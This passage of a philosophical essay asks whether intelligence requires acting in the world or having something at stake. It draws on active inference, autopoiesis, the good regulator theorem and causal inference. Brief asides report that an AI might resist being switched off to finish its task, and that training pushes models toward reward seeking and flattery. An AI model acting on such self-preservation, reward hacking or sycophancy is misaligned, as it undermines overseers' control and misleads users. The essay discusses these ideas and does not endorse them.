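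The text came from people who had acted. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a cultural technology that lets people use information others have accumulated. On this view, a model can benefit from centuries of human trial and error without repeating any of it. It would still depend on action, because nobody could have built it if people had never acted.

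But a system can know something that another system acted to find out. Sutton himself mentions that each child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas engineers could let one machine learn and then copy what it had learned into others. A copy could know what happens to a dropped glass without having dropped one. So even if all knowledge of the world ultimately depends on someone's actions, it doesn't follow that every intelligent machine has to act.

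### Building in a different order

Cisek's contrast between evolution and engineering is another reason for caution, because engineers don't have to add abilities in the order that evolution did. Bennett illustrates how earlier steps limit later ones with an analogy. Houses had electricity before they had television, so television sets had to run on the existing voltage. Every television needs electricity, but the voltage was an accident of history, and a manufacturer could have designed a set for a different one.

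Control of action may be something later abilities had to fit simply because it evolved first, or it may be something they can't work without. The order in which the abilities evolved is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide between them.

Machines have acquired some abilities in a different order than animals did. Almost 40 years ago, the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Patel made a related point to Sutton, that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems, which hardly any animal can, but don't keep learning throughout their lives as all mammals do. Since machines learned mathematics first, hard reasoning doesn't seem to need a squirrel's abilities as a foundation.

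Sutton's partial answer is that doing mathematics means working out the consequences of given assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be discovered. Success in mathematics therefore counts against the broad claim that all intelligence must be built the way evolution built it, but not against the narrower claim that knowledge of the physical world comes from acting.

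### Which parts of an animal would a machine need?

The phrase "control of action" covers moving around, having drives such as hunger and fear, and pursuing particular outcomes. These always occur together in animals, but several researchers think a machine could have some without the others.

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence requires movement but not animal drives. The neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, builds a model of a coffee cup by combining what a finger feels with where the finger is as it moves over the cup. Hawkins thinks an intelligent machine would have to learn similarly, although its movements could be virtual, such as following links between web pages. He attributes hunger, fear and sexual desire mainly to older parts of the brain, which he thinks engineers need not copy. In his view,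 a model of the world has no goals of its own, just as a map does not determine where a traveller goes.

If Hawkins is right, the learning claim could be true while the stake claim is false. But he may divide the brain too sharply. Cisek thinks the cortex evolved from a region that guided foraging, which would have tied it closely to an animal's needs from the start. And since every animal that explores also has needs, studying normal animals won't easily show whether exploration alone would be enough.

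In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun separate intelligence from the instinct to survive. They compare intelligence to horns and claws, which help an animal survive but don't give it the desire to dominate others. AI systems have not had to evolve the survival instincts that natural selection gave animals. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". All three still see some connection between intelligence and goals. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but they expect people to choose the goal.

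Zador and LeCun's examples from animals show that intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. But both still avoid danger and look for food, so they don't show that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. For that claim, Zador and LeCun rely on machines having a different origin from animals. Critics answer that a machine with no survival instinct might still try to stay switched on, because it could not otherwise complete its assigned task.

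Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying that, over four billion years, anything that wants to survive has learned to lie and manipulate. The magazine's writer suggests that this may be a skewed view of evolution, and most plants and bacteria are hard to fit into it. Even if Harari were right, his claim would apply only to things that want to survive. He says that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but his evidence for this comes from the recent behaviour of AI systems, not from evolution.

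### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy thinks Sutton is trying to build animals, while language model developers are building what he calls "ghosts". Evolution shaped animals, but developers make ghosts by training them to imitate what people have written. He describes this training as "crappy evolution" because it gives a system a useful starting point in a way that engineers can carry out. He thinks it fills the system with knowledge and also produces general methods for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the methods, which he calls a "cognitive core".

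His contrast supports the objection to the argument from evolution, because it identifies a second process that can produce at least some intelligent abilities. But it also limits the objection, because the difference between rewarding accurate prediction and rewarding successful behaviour is clearest at the first stage of training. After learning to predict text, most models go through reinforcement learning, which Karpathy says gives them an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also compare versions of a model by how much people use them, which favours flattery. At these later stages, what a model does affects which version is kept, much as an animal's behaviour affects whether it survives.

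Karpathy expects that developers could make ghosts more like animals, but thinks the two might also grow further apart. In *speaking with ghosts*, lnebres quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris similarly told Quanta Magazine (2025) that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" and not recreating human biology. Michael Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) rejects the idea that only natural evolution can produce a true agent. If he is right, a machine with no evolutionary past could still have goals, though this doesn't mean it would need them to be intelligent.

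### What evidence would help?

Another clever animal would do little to strengthen the claim about necessity, because its ancestors would have gone through the same kind of selection. Systems in which learning and acting can be separated would provide more useful evidence. Engineers could give two similar machines the same amount of experience and computing power, but let only one choose its actions while the other received recordings. If the second machine remained much worse at predicting unfamiliar events, even after receiving far more recordings, that would support the view that learning requires acting. If it caught up, that view would be less plausible.

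The source of the recordings would also matter, because a machine that learns from human writing may be relying on what people discovered by acting. Fixed cameras and weather stations record a great deal that nobody's actions caused. If a machine acquired broad knowledge of the physical world from those recordings, that would be strong evidence against the claim that someone has to act before anyone can understand the world. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the recordings might have left out too much.

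Sutton's squirrel argument needs a different test. Engineers would have to build a robot that could live as a squirrel does, then find out how much they had to add before it could learn a language or prove a theorem. If a few changes were enough, Sutton would be right about how much of human intelligence a squirrel already has. But a machine that learned the same things without ever living like a squirrel would still show that there is another way to learn them.

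## Must an intelligent system have something at stake?

According to the stake claim, a mind must act successfully to stay in existence, as a squirrel must find food or starve. A weather program doesn't meet this condition, because it will run until someone switches it off, even if it keeps forecasting badly. Supporters think that only the need to keep itself in existence gives a system goals of its own, and that without this need nothing it detects could matter to it.

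Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, distinguish information from meaning. Information is a statistical correlation between the states of two systems. Meaning, as they use the word, is relevance to a system's own needs and concerns. A setting in the weather program that rises whenever the air gets damp carries information about humidity, but dampness is neither good nor bad for the program. A woodlouse dries out easily, so damp air can save its life. The stake claim therefore requires more than the content claim, because a system could have a state that is accurate about humidity even if humidity doesn't matter to the system.

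They also think needs solve the practical problem of relevance. A robot that knows many facts has to pick out the few that bear on its present situation, and it can't check them all. AI researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. On this view, organisms seldom face it because they perceive their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start.

### Systems that produce themselves

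The stake claim draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own parts. In a cell, enzymes make the materials of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars and people have to build and repair it. Kiverstein and colleagues call a cell's organisation precarious, because each process would break down if the others stopped supporting it. Unlike a stone, which can last a million years without doing anything, a cell falls apart if it stops working.

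Self-production alone doesn't explain how a situation could be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added another condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is heading toward or away from the limits of what it can survive, and if it is heading toward them, it changes course before it reaches them. For example, a bacterium turns when it swims into lower and lower concentrations of sugar, even though it isn't starving yet.

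With Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde, Di Paolo later proposed three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so no observer has to decide where it begins and ends.
- Normativity: the system regulates what it does by a standard that comes from its own organisation.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system changes its relation to its surroundings and does not merely respond to them.

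A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. A thermostat arguably meets the third, since it controls the boiler, but not the other two, because its manufacturer gave it its casing and its owner chose its target temperature of 20 degrees.

Engineers have found it very hard to build machines that produce their own bodies. Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that a robot might instead acquire habits, meaning patterns of behaviour that persist only because the agent keeps performing them. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of having coffee or a cigarette on waking. The habit fades if the smoker stops for long enough, so, like a cell, it has to keep itself going. A robot with habits would have its own reason to treat some situations as good and others as bad. But a habit such as smoking can persist while harming the smoker. If habits count, a way of behaving can be at stake, and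 it is less obvious that a machine needs a body that can die.

### Could an algorithm have goals of its own?

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms cannot have the agency that organisms have, because the two have fundamentally different architectures. He would drop the term "AI agent" and rename the field "algorithmic mimicry". In an organism, the parts produce the whole and the whole maintains the parts, from molecules up to the body. Jaeger thinks natural agency requires this "hierarchical circularity", and that the architecture of algorithms is "too flat" for it, however large a model becomes. A program can rewrite its own code, but its processor is made in a factory and would still exist if the program deleted itself.

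Jaeger also concludes that AI researchers can't create general intelligence within their current framework. This conclusion assumes that general intelligence depends on natural agency. A program that doesn't maintain its own processor has no life to protect, but it doesn't follow that there is some problem it can't solve. The word "mimicry" suggests that the program would only seem to solve problems, but for many problems, producing a correct answer is enough to solve them. For example, a program that produces a correct proof has proved the theorem.

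The argument also applies only to algorithms, not to everything people might build. A machine whose materials rebuilt one another, as a cell's do, could have the circularity Jaeger describes without being made of living tissue.

### Survival as the avoidance of surprise

The theory of active inference tries to describe the connection between life and mind mathematically. It holds that organisms perceive and act to keep their observations close to those they expect and prefer. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) starts from the fact that an organism can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water.

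The theory calls an observation surprising if the organism's model of the world makes it improbable. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ P(o), where P(o) is the probability the model gives it. Engineers use the same quantity to score forecasts, and it doesn't measure whether the organism feels surprised. If a fish's model gives a probability of 99 percent to feeling water around it and 1 percent to feeling air, then feeling water has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and feeling air about 6.6 bits. A fish that is often out of water will not live long.

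An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can calculate a related quantity, variational free energy:

F = −log₂ P(o) + D

D is the gap between what the organism believes about the causes of its observation and what it ought to believe, given its model. Since D is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, and an organism that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low. It can lower free energy through perception, by changing its beliefs to reduce D, or through action, by changing what it senses to reduce surprise.

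Active inference treats preferences as a kind of expectation. A person's model gives a high probability to a body temperature of about 37 degrees, so a chill is surprising, and putting on a coat removes the surprise. In ordinary life, of course, someone can want to be warm and expect to be cold. When an organism plans, the theory therefore compares two sets of probabilities, one for what the organism forecasts and one for what it prefers. It scores each possible action a by its expected free energy:

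G(a) = Σ q(o|a) log₂[q(o|a)/c(o)] + Σ q(s|a) H(o|s)

- q(o|a) is the forecast probability of observing o after the action.
- c(o) is the probability of o according to the organism's preferences.
- q(s|a) is the forecast probability that the world will be in the hidden state s.
- H(o|s) is how uncertain the observation would still be, in bits, if the organism knew the hidden state.

The first sum, the risk, measures how far the forecast departs from the preferences. The second, the ambiguity, measures how unreliably the observations would indicate the hidden state. The organism takes the action with the lowest total.

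Suppose a lizard's preferences give 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. It can go to a rock that it thinks is 80 percent likely to be sunny. It will certainly feel warm there if the rock is sunny and cold if not. Or it can go under a bush, where shifting patches of light will make it feel warm 90 percent of the time, whatever else is true. The risk of the rock is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or about 0.06, and its ambiguity is zero. The bush has no risk, because the lizard's forecast matches its preferences exactly, but its ambiguity is 0.47.

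| Preference for warmth | Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Rock | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | Bush | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | Rock | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 0.999 | Bush | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The lizard is more likely to be warm under the bush, but it goes to the rock to find out whether the rock is in the sun. If it needs warmth so badly that its preference for warmth rises to 0.999, it chooses the bush. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of expected free energy, which includes both pragmatic value (how close the outcomes are to the preferred ones) and epistemic value (how much uncertainty the action removes).

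The calculation is the same wherever the preference comes from. The 0.999 could reflect a lizard's blood temperature, or a programmer could have typed it in. If the lizard had no preference, with 0.5 for warm and 0.5 for cold, it would still choose the rock, by 0.28 to 1.00, only to find out about the sun. So the mathematics describes how a system with needs might act, but it applies equally well to a system with assigned preferences or one that acts only to gain information.

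We can't tell from free energy alone which systems have needs. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually synchronise, and that we can describe each as inferring the other's motion and minimising free energy. They call this "mere active inference". They reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose among actions based on expected free energy, which the pendulums don't do.

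### The case against passive AI

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston, use this framework to argue that generative AI lacks something essential to "genuine understanding", the ability to test its predictions by acting. They accept that brains and generative AI systems both learn models that predict what they will receive. But an animal uses its model to control its body and stay alive, so the model must predict what the animal will sense as a result of its own actions, and each action tests the model. A lizard that climbs onto a rock expecting warmth and finds it cold learns that it was wrong. A system trained on a fixed collection of text can also make wrong predictions, but it can't intervene in the world to find out which of its ideas are correct.

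Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, describe a second benefit of having a body. Organisms learn what matters to them through interoception, the sensing of their own internal states. Their models therefore include what is good or bad for them, and need not represent everything else in great detail.

The argument about intervention supports the learning claim but not the stake claim, because even a robot that nothing could damage might test its model by pushing objects. Only the argument about interoception supports the stake claim, because interoception explains why an animal learns about some things and ignores others. But a language model learns from text by people who had needs and wrote about what mattered to them, so their needs may partly determine what it learns, even if it has none itself.

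*Shared worlds, shared minds* is also more cautious than *Generating meaning*. It allows that agency may be unnecessary if a system has enough varied data, but warns that a system confined to human data may never get beyond what people already know. It also describes a hypothetical digital sports coach that learns by seeing which advice improves athletes' performance. The coach would learn by acting, even though it would have no body and nothing to lose.

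A system that learned passively need not stay passive. In 2023, Kulveit argued in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models fit active inference except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and he gave reasons why the loop might close. Developers have since connected many models to software tools, and the models receive the tools' results before taking the next step. *Active inference goes to school* defends the importance of active learning but grants that we can't rule out understanding in systems without bodies. It adds that any such understanding would still rest on human bodily experience.

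### A simulated bacterium

If a machine needs a stake, perhaps a simulated one would do. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and others in which an artificial bacterium chose between running (swimming straight ahead) and tumbling (turning in a new direction). It compared the two by how well each would satisfy its preferences and how much it would learn. It tumbled when running had the lower value, and kept tumbling until running had the higher value again. This produced at least some of the movement toward food that real bacteria show. Kiverstein and colleagues regard this as a minimal form of adaptivity, because the bacterium used changes in its free energy as a sign of how well it was doing.

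Critics doubt that the mathematics can capture real agency. Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object that history permanently changes organisms, as in metamorphosis, whereas a system that always returns to the same set of states retains no effect of its past. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in the simple systems they examined, the free energy principle applied only where the system and its surroundings influenced each other symmetrically, which would rule out interactional asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can break their assumptions for a while and still conform to them on average. They concede that nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

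They also raise a more basic worry that a model of autonomy might not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence might not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings and doesn't produce itself. Froese, one of the three, had made a similar argument with Shigeru Taguchi. They think an organism has concerns of its own because its existence depends on what it does. A simulated agent exists because someone is running a program, whatever the agent does inside it.

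The force of this objection depends on what we are modelling. A simulated rainstorm produces no rain, but a simulated pocket calculator really adds. Metabolism is like the rain, since a model of digestion provides no nourishment. If having something at stake consists in metabolism, the simulated bacterium has nothing at stake. But predicting and reasoning may be more like adding, in which case a simulation could really do both while still being only a model of something alive.

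### Equal scores, different brains

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, used simulated evolution to ask what a system needs to have goals. Each "animat", or artificial animal, lived in a small grid where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden elements that could link them, all of which were either on or off. None of these elements were connected at the start. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and selection favoured the animats that dealt correctly with the most blocks.

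Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores. In six of them, the brains had elements that fed signals back to one another. In the other seven, signals ran only forward from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis compared one brain of each type using Φ (phi), a measure from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. Roughly, Φ measures how much of the influence between a system's parts would be lost if the system were divided. It is zero for a one-way brain, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. In the other brain, two hidden elements constrained each other, so together their Φ was above zero. On this measure, the one-way brain was only a cascade of switches, while the two hidden elements formed a causally autonomous entity.

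Both brains performed perfectly, so an observer could not have told them apart by their scores. Albantakis concludes that we should ask what a system is, not just what it does, to find out whether its goals mean anything to it. She also says that intelligent behaviour doesn't require autonomy, because in theory a one-way network could perform any task given enough elements and time. However, the animats evolved more integrated brains when the task needed more memory, as in the harder version, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Feedback lets a brain do more with fewer elements, which may be why evolution favoured it.

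The experiment shows that a system can perform well without one kind of autonomy, but it is weaker evidence about stakes. Two elements in a loop don't produce or repair themselves, and the experimenters imposed the goal of catching blocks on every population. Albantakis thinks the animats are still a long way from having goals of their own. The task was also extremely simple, so we can't assume that one-way brains of a practical size could match integrated ones at everything people do.

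### Is survival just a hard goal?

Some researchers would rather give machines a real stake than simulate one. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed robots with vulnerable bodies that they would have to keep in working order. Because the danger would be physical, such a robot would avoid part of the objection to the simulated bacterium. But it would still not be autopoietic unless it also produced its own parts.

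In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) doubt that intelligence needs a vulnerable body. They define intelligence by four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. This definition requires goals, but survival need not be one of them. They call survival "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" and suggest that organisms had to be intelligent because staying alive in a changing world is so hard. A complex enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could require intelligence too. They argue that a system does need grounding, meaning that its symbols have consistent connections to something outside them.

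They imagine, for example, a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It can search the internet, keep notes, and write and sell its own software. A cooperative human transfers money and gives it access to websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the model. It compares what its different products earn and puts more effort into the best ones. Its mistakes are corrected by feedback from the world, in this case whether customers pay.

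This is only a thought experiment, and Ma and Narayanan expect that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to simulate a world as rich as the real one. Supporters of the stake claim will add that the money matters only to the human. Ma and Narayanan can accept this, because they think an assigned goal is enough and an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent.

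People also have goals that could not help them survive. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, compare agents by their "cognitive light cones", the scale in space and time of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a project they will not live to finish. Such goals may have grown out of simpler ones that served survival, but someone who has them is no longer trying only to stay alive.

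The same article has some of the better evidence that self-maintenance and intelligence go together. Flatworms' heads rapidly disintegrate in a barium solution. The worms then grow new heads that work in barium, and they do this by changing the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes. Nothing in their history had prepared them for barium. Few machines can recover from a problem their designers never considered. But flatworms are also unusually good at regenerating, so the experiment doesn't show that they succeeded because they had something to lose.

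### Intelligence or interests?

Both a bacterium and a physicist can die, so having something at stake can't explain why the physicist can work out so much more. It might still be necessary for intelligence. The relevance problem is the best reason to think so, because a system with no concerns would have no reason to consider one fact before another.

But an assigned goal can provide such a reason. A chess program that has to win should attend to its king's safety and ignore the colour of the board, even though losing won't hurt it. A system also can't tell from a need alone which facts are relevant. Pezzulo and Levin mention a thirsty person stranded on an island who lights a fire to attract a passing ship. Thirst is a reason to look for water, but working out that smoke might bring some takes knowledge and reasoning. Active inference hasn't removed this difficulty either, since Kiverstein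 and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have specified the possible actions in advance in most of its models so far.

Stakes are more useful for explaining interests than for explaining intelligence. A system has interests if things can go well or badly for it. If someone takes away a squirrel's food, the squirrel is worse off. If someone scrambles the weather program's settings, its forecasts get worse, but this harms the people who relied on them, not the program. Similarly, switching off a program that proved theorems might do it no harm, and its proofs would still be valid.

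Needing to keep oneself in existence may not be the right test even for having interests. Strawson's Weather Watchers can do nothing to preserve themselves, yet rain disappoints them, so the weather can be bad for them. An immortal being that could suffer would also have a great deal at stake in how others treated it. A plant does maintain itself, but philosophers disagree about whether it has interests if it feels nothing.

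Supporters of the stake claim can still say that a system with no interests doesn't really understand its own proofs, because nothing matters to it. If they mean it will fail at some problems a living thing could solve, they can name those problems and researchers can test the prediction. If they mean it would lack understanding even if it solved every problem, they are using "understanding" to mean something other than the ability to work things out.

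## Can a system learn how the world works without acting in it?

Supporters of the learning claim, such as Sutton, would expect a system that never acts to fail at predicting the results of actions, among other things. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes learning from interaction part of its definition of intelligence. On that definition, a passive learner, meaning a system trained on data that its own actions did not produce, can't be intelligent however much it knows, but the definition doesn't settle how much it could know.

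Mathematicians have mostly studied a related question, which is whether a system that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires modeling it. They thought their theorem also applied to the brain, which regulates the body to survive.

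Their setup has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random. R is what the regulator does. Z is the outcome, which depends on S and R together. They call regulation successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure its variation by its entropy:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z))

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

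Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a controller keeps a room comfortable if it heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days. One controller acts correctly on mild and hot days but tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat. The room is then chilly one day in six and comfortable otherwise, so the entropy of the room's condition is about 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through an abstract example with the same numbers.

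The proof generalises this step. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. So the best possible regulator always gets the same outcome in a given state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same result, such as running a fan and opening a window, but Conant and Ashby consider this unnecessarily complex. A regulator that makes no such random choices takes exactly one action in each state, and they call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

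Most people would mean much more than this by a model. In a well-insulated cellar, doing nothing might keep the temperature steady in any weather. "Do nothing" assigns one action to every state, so it counts as a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. John Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that in the proof the regulator sees the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copied what it saw would also qualify. Low entropy is also not the same as success, since a thermostat that reliably kept a living room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score perfectly.

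Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, provided they were more complex than necessary. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes a different restriction by letting the outcome depend partly on chance, but it doesn't strengthen the notion of a model.

### When does control require a model?

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. The regulator receives information in two parts and must make the best possible decision after receiving both. Storing information takes resources, so it keeps as little of the first part as it can. The second part determines which of many possible decisions it faces.

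The two birds that put the chance of rain at 90 and 60 percent both sheltered, so the note "probably rain" would have served either of them equally well. A wider variety of decisions can require a more detailed note. Suppose two people make the same estimates in the morning and will each face one of many possible bets in the afternoon. If the bet costs 75 dollars and pays 100 if it rains, the person who estimated 90 percent should accept it and the person who estimated 60 percent should refuse, so "probably rain" is no longer enough. If the range of possible bets is wide enough, every difference in probability affects at least one decision, and the smallest note that works for all of them is equivalent to the probabilities themselves.

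*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines having a model so that every successful regulator has one. Under this definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings. One example is a simple thermostat that turns a heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The room warms by one degree each minute the heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off.

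| Heater now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heater a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | On |

The room always stays between 19 and 21 degrees. An observer can interpret the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. Someone who held the first belief while heating the room would expect it to reach 20 or 21. If the thermostat then senses 21, it switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" is true. That belief is less precise than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget. They prove that, given a suitable starting point, an observer can find such an interpretation for any system that keeps conditions within set limits, whether in its surroundings or in its own body.

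However, some of these models are trivial. A doorstop counts as a regulator because it keeps a door open. Since it has only one internal state, an observer can only attribute to it a single belief that never changes, roughly that the door is in a position where it will stay open. The observer also decides what the system's goal is and where its boundary lies, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. The theorem therefore shows that every good regulator can count as having a model, but not that it has learned anything.

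### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. For them, a world model is an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that the world will move from state s to state s′ if the agent takes action a. They make four assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
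- The agent sees the whole state of the world, and with the same history and goal it always does the same thing.
- People can give the agent goals with up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and goals that offer a choice between several such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90 percent as well as a perfect agent.

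From these assumptions they show that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out an approximate world model. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it first steps left, the door must open at most r times in the next ten pushes. If it first steps right, the door must open more than r times. When r is 6, stepping right succeeds with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent steps right. When r is 7, stepping right succeeds with probability 0.38, so it steps left. By raising r until the robot changes direction, the experimenter can estimate that the door opens about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot.

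An imperfect agent may change direction too early or too late, but only within limits. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Longest goal, n | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible must therefore have an accurate model of the door, if it keeps up that rate on long enough goals. But the model can leave out rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 would be about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of it opening.

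The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next moment. Such an agent has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is to open it. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chose perfectly.

They also tested a version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The average error in the recovered models was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that average competence may be enough in simple worlds.

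*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough. But his extension shows that the recovered model may involve very little. His goals have no deadline, and an agent that sees nothing can still reach every state by moving at random for long enough. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely to succeed before it starts moving. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delay counted against the agent.

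Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains a world model. The agent might not use this model to plan.

### From control to models, but not back

All these results show that a system that controls something has a model, in some sense, but not that a system with a model must control anything. Anyone who can drive across a city without help must know its streets, but someone who has never driven there could know them from a map.

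The results also leave open how the system acquired its model. An engineer could have typed the probabilities into the robot that pushes the door. Richens and colleagues trained their agents on records of randomly chosen actions. The agents were passive learners in that they didn't select these actions, although their data contained many actions and results.

If the theorem is right, a general agent must have a model of how its world works. That is a serious objection to the idea, which Richens and colleagues attribute to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world. But the theorem leaves open whether a machine could learn a complete world model by watching.

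### Why watching can mislead

The best argument against learning by watching is that events can occur together without one causing the other. Suppose someone checks a barometer every morning for 100 days and records whether a storm follows.

| Reading | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 4 |
| Normal | 4 | 76 |

Storms occur on 20 of the 100 days, so the overall probability of a storm is 0.2. After a low reading it is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. The barometer is therefore a very useful guide to the weather. But if someone forces the needle down, the probability of a storm remains 0.2, because a fall in air pressure causes both storms and low readings, and moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure. Statisticians express the difference like this:

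P(storm | low reading) = 0.8

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2

The "do" means that someone sets the reading, regardless of the air pressure. Both probabilities are facts about the world, but only the first appears in the records. The table would also fit a world in which low readings caused storms, where the second probability would be 0.8 too. Another thousand days of similar records wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, even if they made the observer better at forecasting.

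This problem matters only if someone wants to know what an intervention would do. Astronomers learned to predict eclipses from records of earlier ones, although nobody could move the moon. But many other tasks, including almost anything a robot might do, require knowing the effects of interventions.

But the system doesn't have to make the interventions itself. Suppose a child forces the needle down on 50 mornings, chosen by tossing a coin, and storms follow on ten of them. Anyone who reads the child's notebook can learn that the needle doesn't cause storms, without ever touching a barometer. The child has to record which readings were forced, however. If someone mixed those 50 days with the original 100 without marking the forced readings, storms would seem to follow 26 of 70 low readings, or 37 percent, which is neither the rate for natural low readings nor the rate for forced ones. The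 coin matters too, because if the child had pushed the needle down only under black clouds, storms would have followed more often, and a reader might have blamed the needle.

A passive learner can sometimes learn how the world works without any deliberate intervention. If a few barometers jam at "low" for reasons unconnected with the weather, and the records include this, the broken barometers provide almost the same evidence as the child.

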